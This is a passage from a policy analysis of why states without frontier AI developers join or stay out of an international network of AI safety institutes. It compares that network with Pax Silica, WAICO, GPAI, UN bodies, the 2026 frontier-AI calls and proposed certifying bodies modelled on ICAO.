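The learning and access accounts do not easily explain India's absence from the Network. India has many engineers, relies heavily on foreign models and has its own institute, so it could probably gain as much from joint tests as Korea does. The Indian government said it wanted the institute to do home-grown research suited to India's languages and social conditions. The Network's members did similar work in their multilingual tests, which makes India's absence more surprising. India's ambition to lead the developing world offers a partial explanation, but it is unclear whether the founders ever invited India or India asked to join.

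Brazil is further evidence that a government can want strict rules without joining the network. It says it prefers a larger forum. When it hosted the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025, they called for global AI governance centred on the United Nations, and India also supported the statement. A government with this view might see little point in joining a small group whose members the United States announced. This fits the influence account fairly well, because Brazil would have a vote at the UN and could build a coalition there. But a government can support both forums, as Singapore does.

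Germany had signed the Seoul statement and had the expertise to take part, yet it went about two years without a seat of its own. It could have joined without an institute, as France did. Five of the other six G7 countries had seats, so a German government worried about its status or about exclusion would have had reason to hurry. The learning account explains the delay better, because Germany plans to join now that it is creating an institute whose staff could take part in the tests. But the EU's AI Office already represented Germany, so it had little to lose by waiting, whatever its motive. Bitkom also argued that Germany needed the institute to deal with AI companies on equal terms, a reason that doesn't depend on the Network.

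Members' actions after joining are more informative. Some took on harder tests in 2025, which fits the learning account, and four wrote papers in 2026, which fits the influence account. Canada ran no models in the tests but wrote a paper that would give members more information than the public, which fits the access and influence accounts better than the learning account. One motive need not explain every member's decision to join.

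### Did members change their rules?

Several members have changed their AI policies in different directions since the Network first met in November 2024. South Korea's parliament passed its framework law in December 2024, and Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and sets no penalties for companies. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Australia had proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024, but its national plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

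None of these decisions appears to result from membership. Korean legislators had debated AI bills for years before the Network existed, and the EU's AI Act was already in force. There is also no clear public example of a member writing the Network's guidance into binding law.

The absence of new rules is weak evidence for the discretion account, which holds that members joined because they wanted to avoid such rules. A lack of time could also explain it. The members published their first detailed guidance only in July 2026, and a government would normally need much more time than has passed since then to turn it into law. The guidance also sets no pass marks that a law could copy.

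Members have changed their institutions more than their laws. France, Australia and Kenya, the three that joined without an institute, have since announced or created one. Membership could have caused this, since their officials had to work with colleagues from established institutes. But India and Germany also announced institutes without having seats of their own. Korea opened its institute in the month of the first meeting, so it must have planned it earlier, much as states in von Stein's data changed their behaviour before accepting Article VIII. Estimating the effect of membership would require knowing how many similar outsiders created institutes in the same period.

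### What evidence is missing

Most of the evidence that would separate the accounts probably exists in emails, drafts and meeting notes that governments have not published.

| Dispute | Missing evidence | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Do members get something outsiders can't? | What members exchange, and which requests from outsiders they refuse | For access: institutes share test details with Kenya but refuse them to a similar outsider |
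| Is the wording loose by choice? | Earlier drafts and members' objections | For discretion: members reject firm thresholds even after reliable tests exist |
| Do staff gain skill? | The quality of evaluators' work before and after joint tests | For learning: members improve more than outsiders who only read the reports |
| Do members value the seat itself? | Invitations, applications and positions on new members | For status: members oppose qualified peers |
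| Do small members shape texts? | Dated drafts that identify who proposed each change | For influence: their proposals survive over the objections of larger members |
| Does joining change domestic rules? | Policies of members and similar outsiders from before 2024 | For an effect of membership: members' rules change more from the same starting point |

The members could produce some of this evidence themselves. If twenty outside governments wanted to take part in the next joint test and there was room for only ten, the organisers could draw lots and give all twenty teams the same evaluation exercise before the test and six months after it. If the ten participating teams improved much more than the others, their governments' enthusiasm could not explain the difference, because the ten were chosen at random. With ten teams in each group, only a large difference would be convincing. The experiment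 would also measure what governments can learn, not why they join.

Other evidence would take almost no effort to gather. The American officials who assembled the first group in 2024 presumably know which governments they approached and which declined. A list of those governments would explain India's absence better than any comparison of its policies with Korea's.

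## How the Network compares with other clubs

India has no seat in the Network, but by June 2026 it belonged to Pax Silica, another group led by the United States. Reluctance to join a club of American allies therefore can't fully explain its absence. Pax Silica offers its members very different things from the Network, and governments can also choose among several other AI bodies. Comparing what these bodies offer and what they require in return gives some idea of why a government would spend its specialists' time on the Network.

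### Pax Silica

Pax Silica deals with the goods and infrastructure behind AI, such as chips, minerals, energy and ports. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel were among the first to sign. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported that the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the launch without signing. Both joined within months.

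In June, The National listed 20 countries and the EU as members of the group. By November, the group had 26 member countries and the EU, with Canada, Estonia and Taiwan as observers. Governments join by signing the founding declaration, but American officials convene the meetings and announce the projects, so they largely set the agenda.

A planned project called Pax Pass would give partners pre-approved, faster processing when they ship valuable AI goods through Panama. This is a good example of a club good, because officials could easily refuse it to a non-member's cargo. In March the State Department also announced an investor consortium.

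Pax Silica did not protect its members' access to frontier models. In June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica event, and Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. The US export order on Anthropic's models, issued that month, made no exception for Pax Silica countries. A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was based on that understanding.

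Members' duties have been light so far, but they may grow. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom) signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect, and reaffirmed that they would cooperate to enforce their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on the security of AI systems. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, adds that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

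Enforcing such policies can cost a country more than attending the Network's meetings. For example, a Korean chip company might lose sales in China if its government agreed to stricter export controls. Even so, six of the Network's ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Canada, the EU, France and Kenya did not.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* also listed Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counted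 ten African and twelve Asian countries.

China presented WAICO as open to any sovereign state. According to Xinhua, the organisation's purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and make the technology beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no voting rules, and no duties for members beyond these general aims. China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters, which gives it an advantage in setting the agenda.

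No benefit is clearly exclusive to WAICO's members. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars but offered them to developing countries in general, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also promised cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Kenya could therefore benefit from Chinese training without joining WAICO. Members might get priority later, and a government might join to please an important trading partner.

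The influence account offers another reason to join at the start, because founders can take part while the organisation is still making its rules. Brazil's membership fits this account, because WAICO is open to the same countries as the UN, Brazil's preferred forum. But WAICO's founding members will have to compete with China for influence, much as the Network's smaller members compete with the United States and Britain.

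### The OECD and the United Nations

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in June 2020, after Canada and France proposed it. Its members are 28 countries and the EU, and the OECD hosts it. Its founders tied membership to human rights and shared democratic values. Members sit on its council and can influence which projects it takes up, but outsiders can read the resulting reports. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles are not binding, and countries outside the OECD can adhere to them.

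Every member of the Network except Kenya also belongs to GPAI. The Network's joint tests suit governments' technical specialists, while an official who wants to discuss AI's effect on jobs would get more from the OECD.

The United Nations is open to far more countries than the Network. In 2025 its General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, but governments cannot join the panel, whose members are experts serving in a personal capacity. The panel published its first thematic brief in 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres invited staff of AI developers and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose duties on a state.

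This openness means that no UN member has to worry about exclusion, but taking part brings hardly any status. The UN may be most attractive to countries that need money and trained staff before they can test models. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, dpa-AFX reported. Gill, his technology envoy, said the framework would help countries build their own safety infrastructure and would not be a treaty or a regulation. To show why this help is needed, he said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

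### An index of fifteen AI bodies and texts

Before WAICO's founding, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its planned design with fourteen other AI institutions, agreements and laws. They recorded how each one admits members, gave it a breadth score from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body, and counted how many of five features it had, such as a secretariat, a budget and voting rules. They also calculated an index of its priorities:

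orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each principle counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much a founding text emphasises it. A text that fully emphasised rights and safety, gave half weight to openness and omitted the rest would score 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The EU's AI Act received the lowest possible score, −2.

| Institution or text | Entry rule | Breadth | Orientation | Features (of 5) |
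|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all states | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all states | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| GPAI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| The Network | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |

The five researchers, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concluded that no existing multilateral body combined membership open to any state, no test of a state's values and an agenda centred on development. Apart from WAICO, only a 2023 Chinese declaration had all three features, and WAICO would turn that declaration into an organisation. The researchers expected WAICO to attract countries that felt like guests in Western-led bodies.

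The scoring method makes this gap look clearer than it is. Three principles add to the score and two subtract from it, so a text that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state, scores +1. The researchers reasonably describe it as near the centre because it also emphasises human rights, but they describe GPAI's −1 as clearly on the other side. WAICO is alone on its side only if the dividing line falls between +1 and +1.5.

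The Network's scores are also debatable. Guey and colleagues gave it a zero for development, although its mission statement listed including countries at every level of development as one of four priorities. They classed its entry rule as shared values, but alliances with the United States predict its membership about as well.

The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to represent the main groups instead of drawing it at random from the more than a hundred institutions others have counted. It leaves out Pax Silica, which would have tested whether governments care more about values or material benefits. The researchers did not formally check whether different people would give the same scores. They scored WAICO on what China said it would be, but several of the others on negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. WAICO has had a definite list of founding members since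 July, so its score of 1 for organisation is probably out of date.

One testable prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and GPAI. At least two do, Brazil and Serbia, which fits the prediction so far. Another was that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, and Reuters' count of African and Asian founders is consistent with that.

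### Two calls that any government can sign

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a call for an international institution on frontier AI. The first signatories were 20 states and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and by late November Gill put the number at 32 states and the Commission.

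The signatories also want companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. Any government may sign, and signing brings no exclusive benefits.

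Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed in September, so half of the Network's members were on the first list. Japan and South Korea were not on it, although neither has a frontier developer. South Korea has ambitions in AI and may be wary of mandatory tests that could one day apply to its own companies. Britain and France were also missing. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027, and President Emmanuel Macron of France issued his own call in November. Leaders who want recognition or control over the wording have good reason to promote their own text instead of signing someone else's.

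Unlike the Norwegian and Finnish text, Macron's Paris Call for AI Security has AI companies as well as states among its signatories. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as its first state signatories on 9 November. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not listed. By the Bridgetown summit later that month, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI industry leaders.

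Signatory developers promise to tell the public about known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and to build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

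The signatories of the Paris Call committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating risks that would draw on the Network's work. Norway and Bahrain, which had no seat in the Network, therefore agreed to build on its methods. This makes membership somewhat more valuable to a government that wants influence, because more countries may use any wording it gets into the Network's guidance.

Macron told the Bridgetown summit that agreement to the call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. If enough governments imposed this condition, the call would begin to exert the kind of pressure that the FATF's lists do, though mainly on companies. A small country acting alone would risk a developer giving up its market instead of accepting the principles.

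### How the clubs compare on the five motives

Each rating in the table is a judgement of how strong a reason a body gives a state without a frontier developer to join or sign. For implementation discretion, "strong" means governments remain almost entirely free to make their own rules. The table also includes the FATF, the Basel Committee, Codex and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) for comparison.

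| Body | Access | Implementation discretion | Learning | Status | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Moderate: useful contacts, but no models | Strong: the guidance binds nobody | Strong: institutes test models together | Moderate: only ten seats, but little publicity | Moderate: small members write papers, but the US and UK lead drafting |
| Pax Silica | Strong: faster shipping and investment contacts | Moderate: states use their own policies but promise to cooperate on enforcement | Weak: the working groups are still new | Moderate: a seat is less rare since the group grew | Weak: the US convenes it and announces the projects |
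| WAICO | Weak: China offers training to non-members too | Strong: no known duties beyond general aims | Moderate: it promises to build skills but has no record | Moderate: founders stand out, though any state may join | Moderate: the rules are still open, but China hosts it |
| OECD and GPAI | Weak: most results are public | Strong: the AI principles are not binding | Moderate: officials and experts compare policies | Moderate: the OECD has prestige, but GPAI is larger than the Network | Moderate: members sit on GPAI's council |
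| UN panel and dialogue | Weak: nobody is excluded | Strong: neither can impose duties | Moderate: the panel's briefs help, but anyone can read them | Weak: every UN member can take part in the dialogue | Moderate: every state can speak, but talks decide little |
| Norway–Finland call | Weak: signatories get no special benefits | Strong: it isn't binding | Weak: there is no joint work | Moderate: early signatories stood out more than later ones | Moderate: it put a new institution on the UN's agenda, without the US or China |
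| Paris Call | Weak: this would change if markets required it | Strong: no timetable or sanctions | Weak: the planned repository is public | Moderate: leaders appear beside major developers | Moderate: developers signed it, but France led it |
| FATF | Moderate: being listed is costly, but members can be listed too | Weak: assessors check laws and enforcement | Moderate: officials assess other countries' systems | Moderate: it has about forty members | Strong: over 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules |
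| Basel Committee | Weak: outsiders can use its standards | Moderate: the standards aren't law, but members expect each other to adopt them | Strong: supervisors work on difficult rules together | Strong: seats are for major financial centres | Strong: many outsiders adopt what members write |
| Codex | Weak: the standards are public | Moderate: they are voluntary, but trade law can give them force | Moderate: a fund helps poorer members prepare | Weak: almost every country belongs | Strong: each member has one vote |
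| NSG | Moderate: a seat protects nuclear trade, but India could trade without one | Moderate: members issue their own export licences under shared rules | Weak: India's campaign was about other benefits | Strong: India remains outside despite years of trying | Strong: any member can block a decision |

Among the AI groups, only the Network gives officials much chance to learn by running a test and finding out why their result was wrong. Pax Silica gives a government better material reasons to join, which may explain why India is a member of Pax Silica but not of the Network. Pax Silica also gained about twenty members in a year, while the Network gained none. This comparison isn't quite fair, because American officials wanted Pax Silica to grow, and there is no sign that the Network's members tried to recruit anyone after its launch.

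A government can also get some of what the Network offers without joining it. Norway isn't a member, but on 12 November 2026 it and Britain announced that they would explore sharing best practices for AI testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. If these exchanges take place, Norwegian officials could learn directly from the British institute.

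The FATF, the Basel Committee and the NSG give their members more influence than the Network does because their decisions also constrain non-members. Non-members that ignore FATF or NSG rules can lose access to banking or uranium, but an evaluator can ignore the Network's guidance without such a penalty. A Kenyan delegate who improves a sentence in the guidance therefore gains less than an Indian diplomat would from a veto in the NSG.

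### States that join several clubs

Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers as insurance against being let down by one of them. Like other insurance, it usually costs something.

Suppose a country relies on one power for AI technology worth 10 to it, and there is a 20 percent chance that the power will cut it off and leave it with nothing. On average, the country gets 8. If it also joins a rival's club, the first power may trust it less and supply only 8, but the rival will provide 5 if the first power cuts it off. The average falls to 7.4 (80 percent of 8 plus 20 percent of 5), but the worst outcome is 5 instead of 0. A cautious government might accept this. If the first power still supplied 10, the average would rise to 9, and even a government that didn't care about risk would join both clubs.

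South Korea belongs to the Network, Pax Silica and GPAI. The United States is a member of all three, so Korea's memberships do not look like hedging between rival powers. Korea joined them for different purposes. Its evaluators can learn from the Network's joint tests, while Pax Silica is more useful to its chip companies. None of the three would provide a replacement for American models if Washington cut off foreign access again.

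Singapore belongs to the same three groups and also signed the Norway–Finland call. Supporting a new UN institution may give it some protection against the risks of relying on the United States, but the institution doesn't exist yet. The skills its institute has gained from testing downloadable models probably protect it better, since they would help Singapore judge a replacement if it lost access to American models. Singapore would have reason to learn these skills even if it trusted the US government completely.

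The UAE has tied much of its AI industry to the United States. In 2025 the two countries announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and in April 2026 they held the first meeting of a joint working group on AI, according to The National. The UAE signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Norway–Finland call. Eight of the countries that belonged to Pax Silica in June, including Germany and Australia, signed the call in September, as did the European Commission. They evidently saw no conflict between doing business with the United States and asking for mandatory tests of models that are mostly American.

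Neither Xinhua nor Reuters named South Korea, Singapore or the UAE among WAICO's founders, though neither printed the full list. Kazakhstan is more likely to be hedging. It belonged to Pax Silica by June 2026, became a founding member of WAICO in July, and signed the Norway–Finland call in September. On the day of the WAICO signing, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met executives of Chinese technology companies in Shanghai, according to Qazinform's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

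There is no public sign that either side has penalised Kazakhstan for this. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica. When reporters asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry criticised exclusive groupings in AI but did not threaten their members. For now, Kazakhstan may be benefiting from both sides.

If Pax Silica's working groups began to exchange sensitive information about chip smuggling, other members might not want to share it with Kazakhstan, which also belongs to a Chinese-led organisation. Kazakhstan would then have to give something up to stay in both, and its choice would be better evidence of its motives than its three signatures are.

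## Joining a future frontier-standards body

Kazakhstan can belong to American and Chinese groups at the same time because neither has asked it to prove much. A frontier-standards body that checked how well its members enforced common safety rules would be harder to join. A state without a frontier developer would have to pass laws and pay inspectors to join, but it might lose trade if it stayed out.

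### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design for such a body. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) covering all AI outside military and intelligence use. Under its system of jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would check each country's regulatory system, and the country's own regulator would check the companies.

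1. States with advanced AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries do the same.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which works with national regulators to agree on minimum standards.
3. The IAIO examines each country. It checks whether the standards are in national law and whether the regulator can reliably enforce them, much as the FATF's assessors do for money laundering.
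4. Participating countries refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified country.
5. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

Suppose a Kenyan company sells German hospitals scheduling software that runs on an American model. If Germany and the United States have certificates and Kenya doesn't, Germany turns the software away, even though the model is American. A data-centre operator in Nairobi can't buy advanced chips either. Even if Kenya had a certificate, exporting governments could still refuse the chips for other reasons.

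A stricter version would make the import and export restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker usually burdens the government that does it, so each government has a reason to leave the job to others. If every certified country has already written the restrictions into its law, they apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to stop them. Trager and his co-authors acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if one of a few key markets left.

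Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a body like this could start with a few major players agreeing on a partial set of standards, and that those players' trade rules would then give other states a reason to join. This would be a deliberate use of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

The 2023 report also outlines possible national rules. Regulators would license the development of models above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for their chips, guard against theft and report customers who train frontier models. These duties matter to a state without a frontier developer because it may still host a large data centre. The training threshold is one-hundredth of California's, so it would probably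 also cover the largest models from Mistral and Cohere, although under the report's outline regulators would adjust it over time.

### What would be left of the five motives

Discretion over implementation would lose most of its appeal, because a government could still choose its own legal method but not whether to enforce the result. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on what it finds. If the IAIO required regulators to have that power, most of the Network's members would fail their first assessment.

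The access motive would become much stronger only for states that export software or want to build data centres, since they would have a lot to lose without a certificate. States that mainly buy finished AI products would lose little, because the import ban applies to a country's exports.

Members would also gain more from influence than they do in the Network. If Kenya persuaded the other members to accept a cheaper way of inspecting data centres, its own regulator would save money every year. Board seats would therefore matter a great deal. Trager and his co-authors want seats for both frontier and non-frontier states, but point out that powerful states may stay away unless they get extra influence through weighted votes, permanent seats or consensus. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guarantees board seats to the ten countries that its outgoing board judges most advanced in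 atomic energy.

The effect on learning is less clear. A country facing an assessment needs people who understand the standards, which gives its government a reason to train them. But Trager and his co-authors suggest that the IAIO could monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the capacity. This would make certification much cheaper for a country like Kenya, but it could also leave Kenya relying on others to do the testing, as it did in the Network's joint tests, when Singapore ran the tasks that Kenyan staff had written.

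A certificate that any competent government can earn would give its holder little status, although losing one in public might worry investors.

### What happened in civil aviation

Aviation already has a system of this kind. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards and audits each country's oversight of its own aviation industry. The auditors examine, among other things, a country's aviation law, how it licenses people and companies, and whether it fixes the safety problems it finds. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance and can declare a "significant safety concern" if a country can't properly oversee its airlines or airports, but it can't ground an aircraft.

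National regulators penalise countries that fall short of ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets them, and if the regulator fails, the FAA can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. In practice, a poor rating usually stops those airlines from adding US routes and stops US airlines from selling seats on their flights as their own. The EU has related policies, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards.

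Almost every state belongs to ICAO, but in recent years countries have met, on average, only about 65 to 70 percent of the audited requirements. Membership and more than two decades of regular audits have not been enough to produce full adoption.

The American ratings are associated with faster fixes to safety oversight in some cases. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating about fourteen months later. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its rating, from December 2015 to April 2025. Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so the downgrade harmed Thailand less. Thailand moved faster on the safety concern that ICAO had declared in 2015, which had led Japan and South Korea to restrict new Thai flights. ICAO lifted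 the concern in October 2017.

These cases suggest that governments respond to losing a market they use. The cases do not show how much of the improvement the penalty caused, because a country with an ambitious airline may also have a government willing to pay for inspectors. Kenya earned the FAA's top rating in 2017, and Kenya Airways began flying to New York the next year. If the Kenyan government wanted the route, it had good reason to prepare for the assessment, whatever it thought of ICAO.

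Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that agreements tied to trade and finance are the most likely to work. The review mostly compared treaties about trade and finance with treaties about other subjects, so it is only indirect evidence that adding a trade penalty to a safety standard would make the standard more effective.

Aviation is also an easier case than AI. An airport official can see which country's airline has landed, but a customs officer can't see which model wrote a piece of software or where someone adjusted it. The major powers also share most of their interests in aviation, including avoiding crashes. In AI, an American company might worry that inspection would reveal its methods to China. The proposal reduces this risk by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, but the international body then has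 to trust what American officials report about American companies.

### The proposals of 2026

In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. He compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by connecting CAISI, the American institute, with AI safety institutes elsewhere, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* The body would reportedly work on safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked G7 leaders for a forum to set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to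 Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported. The company renewed its call for a US-led coalition in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026).

Lehane's plan gives the Network's members a reason to stay. If the new body grew out of existing institutes, Korea and Canada would already belong to it, and Kenya's institute would have a claim to join. It was unclear in May whether the Trump administration would accept China's participation.

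In the second American proposal, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no role for governments. They hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the administration. Nobody has explained how the authority would punish a company that broke its rules.

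The Kenyan or Australian government could still use the authority's work, for example by refusing to buy any model without a report from a certified auditor. But it would have no vote on what the auditors check, and the companies under examination would decide who qualifies as an auditor. For such a state, the authority would provide free standards but also compete with the bodies where the state has a seat.

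The institution that Norway and Finland proposed would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation", according to the text quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). This less prominent aim may be the most valuable one for states without frontier developers, because a country could then get a reliable judgement of a model without testing it alone.

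In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body with a narrower task: setting containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keeping a registry of serious incidents, which they eventually want to make public. They also said that developers should at first keep frontier models on machines with no connection to outside networks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A public registry would help Barbados whether or not it joined the body. But the containment standards could be a burden, because the scientists want them to apply to organisations that test these models as well as those that build them. A small AI safety institute might have to pay for a secure facility before it could take part in a joint hacking test.

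The UN's proposal is the least demanding and the only one with a price. In Bridgetown, António Guterres called for a risk management framework. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for each country to apply them, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. He wants governments to develop it within a year, but he leaves office in December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them. Guterres told the summit he wanted comparable assessments rather than a single model for every country, WAM (2026) reported.

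The money would come from a separate capacity fund that aims to raise about 3 billion US dollars in initial pledges. Guterres's *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment* lists the fund's purposes as skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. If 100 countries shared it equally, each would get 30 million dollars, about four times what Korea committed to research on AI-generated content in 2024. Testing frontier models would have to compete with schools, hospitals and start-ups for that money. The summit's declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

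| Proposal | Who would decide | What a non-frontier state could gain | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's global body (May) | Governments, led by the US and including China | A seat for its AI safety institute, shared information on risks | None announced |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September) | AI companies | Standards and auditors it can refer to when buying AI | None, since states can't join |
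| Norway–Finland institution (September) | UN members | A say in the standards, trusted evaluation | None announced |
| Scientists' body (October) | Not settled | A registry of incidents, eventually public | None announced |
| UN framework and fund (November) | UN members | Support for national testing, money if donors appear | None |

None of the five proposals includes the trade conditions that make jurisdictional certification costly to ignore. Governments without frontier developers have asked for mandatory tests of other countries' companies. Nobody has yet asked them to accept an audit of their own regulators in return, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would join a body that asked for one.

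### Pricing three kinds of membership

This example uses invented numbers to show how a middle-income state might decide whether to join. The state has no frontier AI developer, but it exports some software and wants to attract data centres. Zero represents its position before any standards body exists.

A voluntary network gives a state skills and contacts worth 3 and takes staff time worth 1. A certifying body brings the same benefits, but the state must spend 12 on a regulator, inspections and new laws. A state that stays out of the certifying body loses 7 in exports and chips. In the last column, a capacity fund pays half the cost of the regulator.

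| | Voluntary network | Certifying body | Certifying body with funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of membership | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Implementation cost | −1 | −12 | −12 |
| Capacity funding | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total if the state joins | 2 | −9 | −3 |
| Total if it stays out | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Better choice | Join | Stay out | Join |

The state joins the network because it benefits from joining. It refuses to join the certifying body, despite the penalty, because complying would cost more than the trade is worth. It joins that body if it receives funding, but ends up 3 units worse off than if nobody had created the body.

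The state will join for any funding above 2, but it needs more than 9 to gain from the body's existence. Founders who want to spend as little as possible on attracting members will offer just above 2, which would leave the state in the position Gruber described. The calculation leaves out the benefit of safer models, which the state would get whether it joined or not. If that benefit were worth more than 3, the state would be better off overall.

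How much a state loses by staying out affects whether it needs help to join. A state with a large software industry might lose 15 and would join without any funding. A poor country with almost no AI exports might lose only 1, so the fund would have to pay it more than 8 to bring it in. The countries least affected by a market penalty often need the most money to comply.

The state could also pretend to comply by passing the required laws, which lowers its payoff by 4, and not enforcing them. It would receive no funding, because the fund pays only for inspectors who actually do the work. Assessors have a 30 percent chance of finding out and withdrawing the certificate, which would lower the payoff by another 7. The state's expected payoff is −3.1 (3 − 4 − 2.1). If no funding is available, pretending is better than both staying out (−7) and complying honestly (−9). If funding is available,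 honest compliance is slightly better, at −3.

Without funding, assessors would have to catch about 86 percent of cheats to make pretending worse than staying out. With funding, catching 29 percent is enough to make honesty the best choice. Walter's account of mock compliance in Asia suggests that catching most cheats is difficult, so a certifying body might need a fund as much for enforcement as for fairness.

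### Could middle powers make market access depend on safety?

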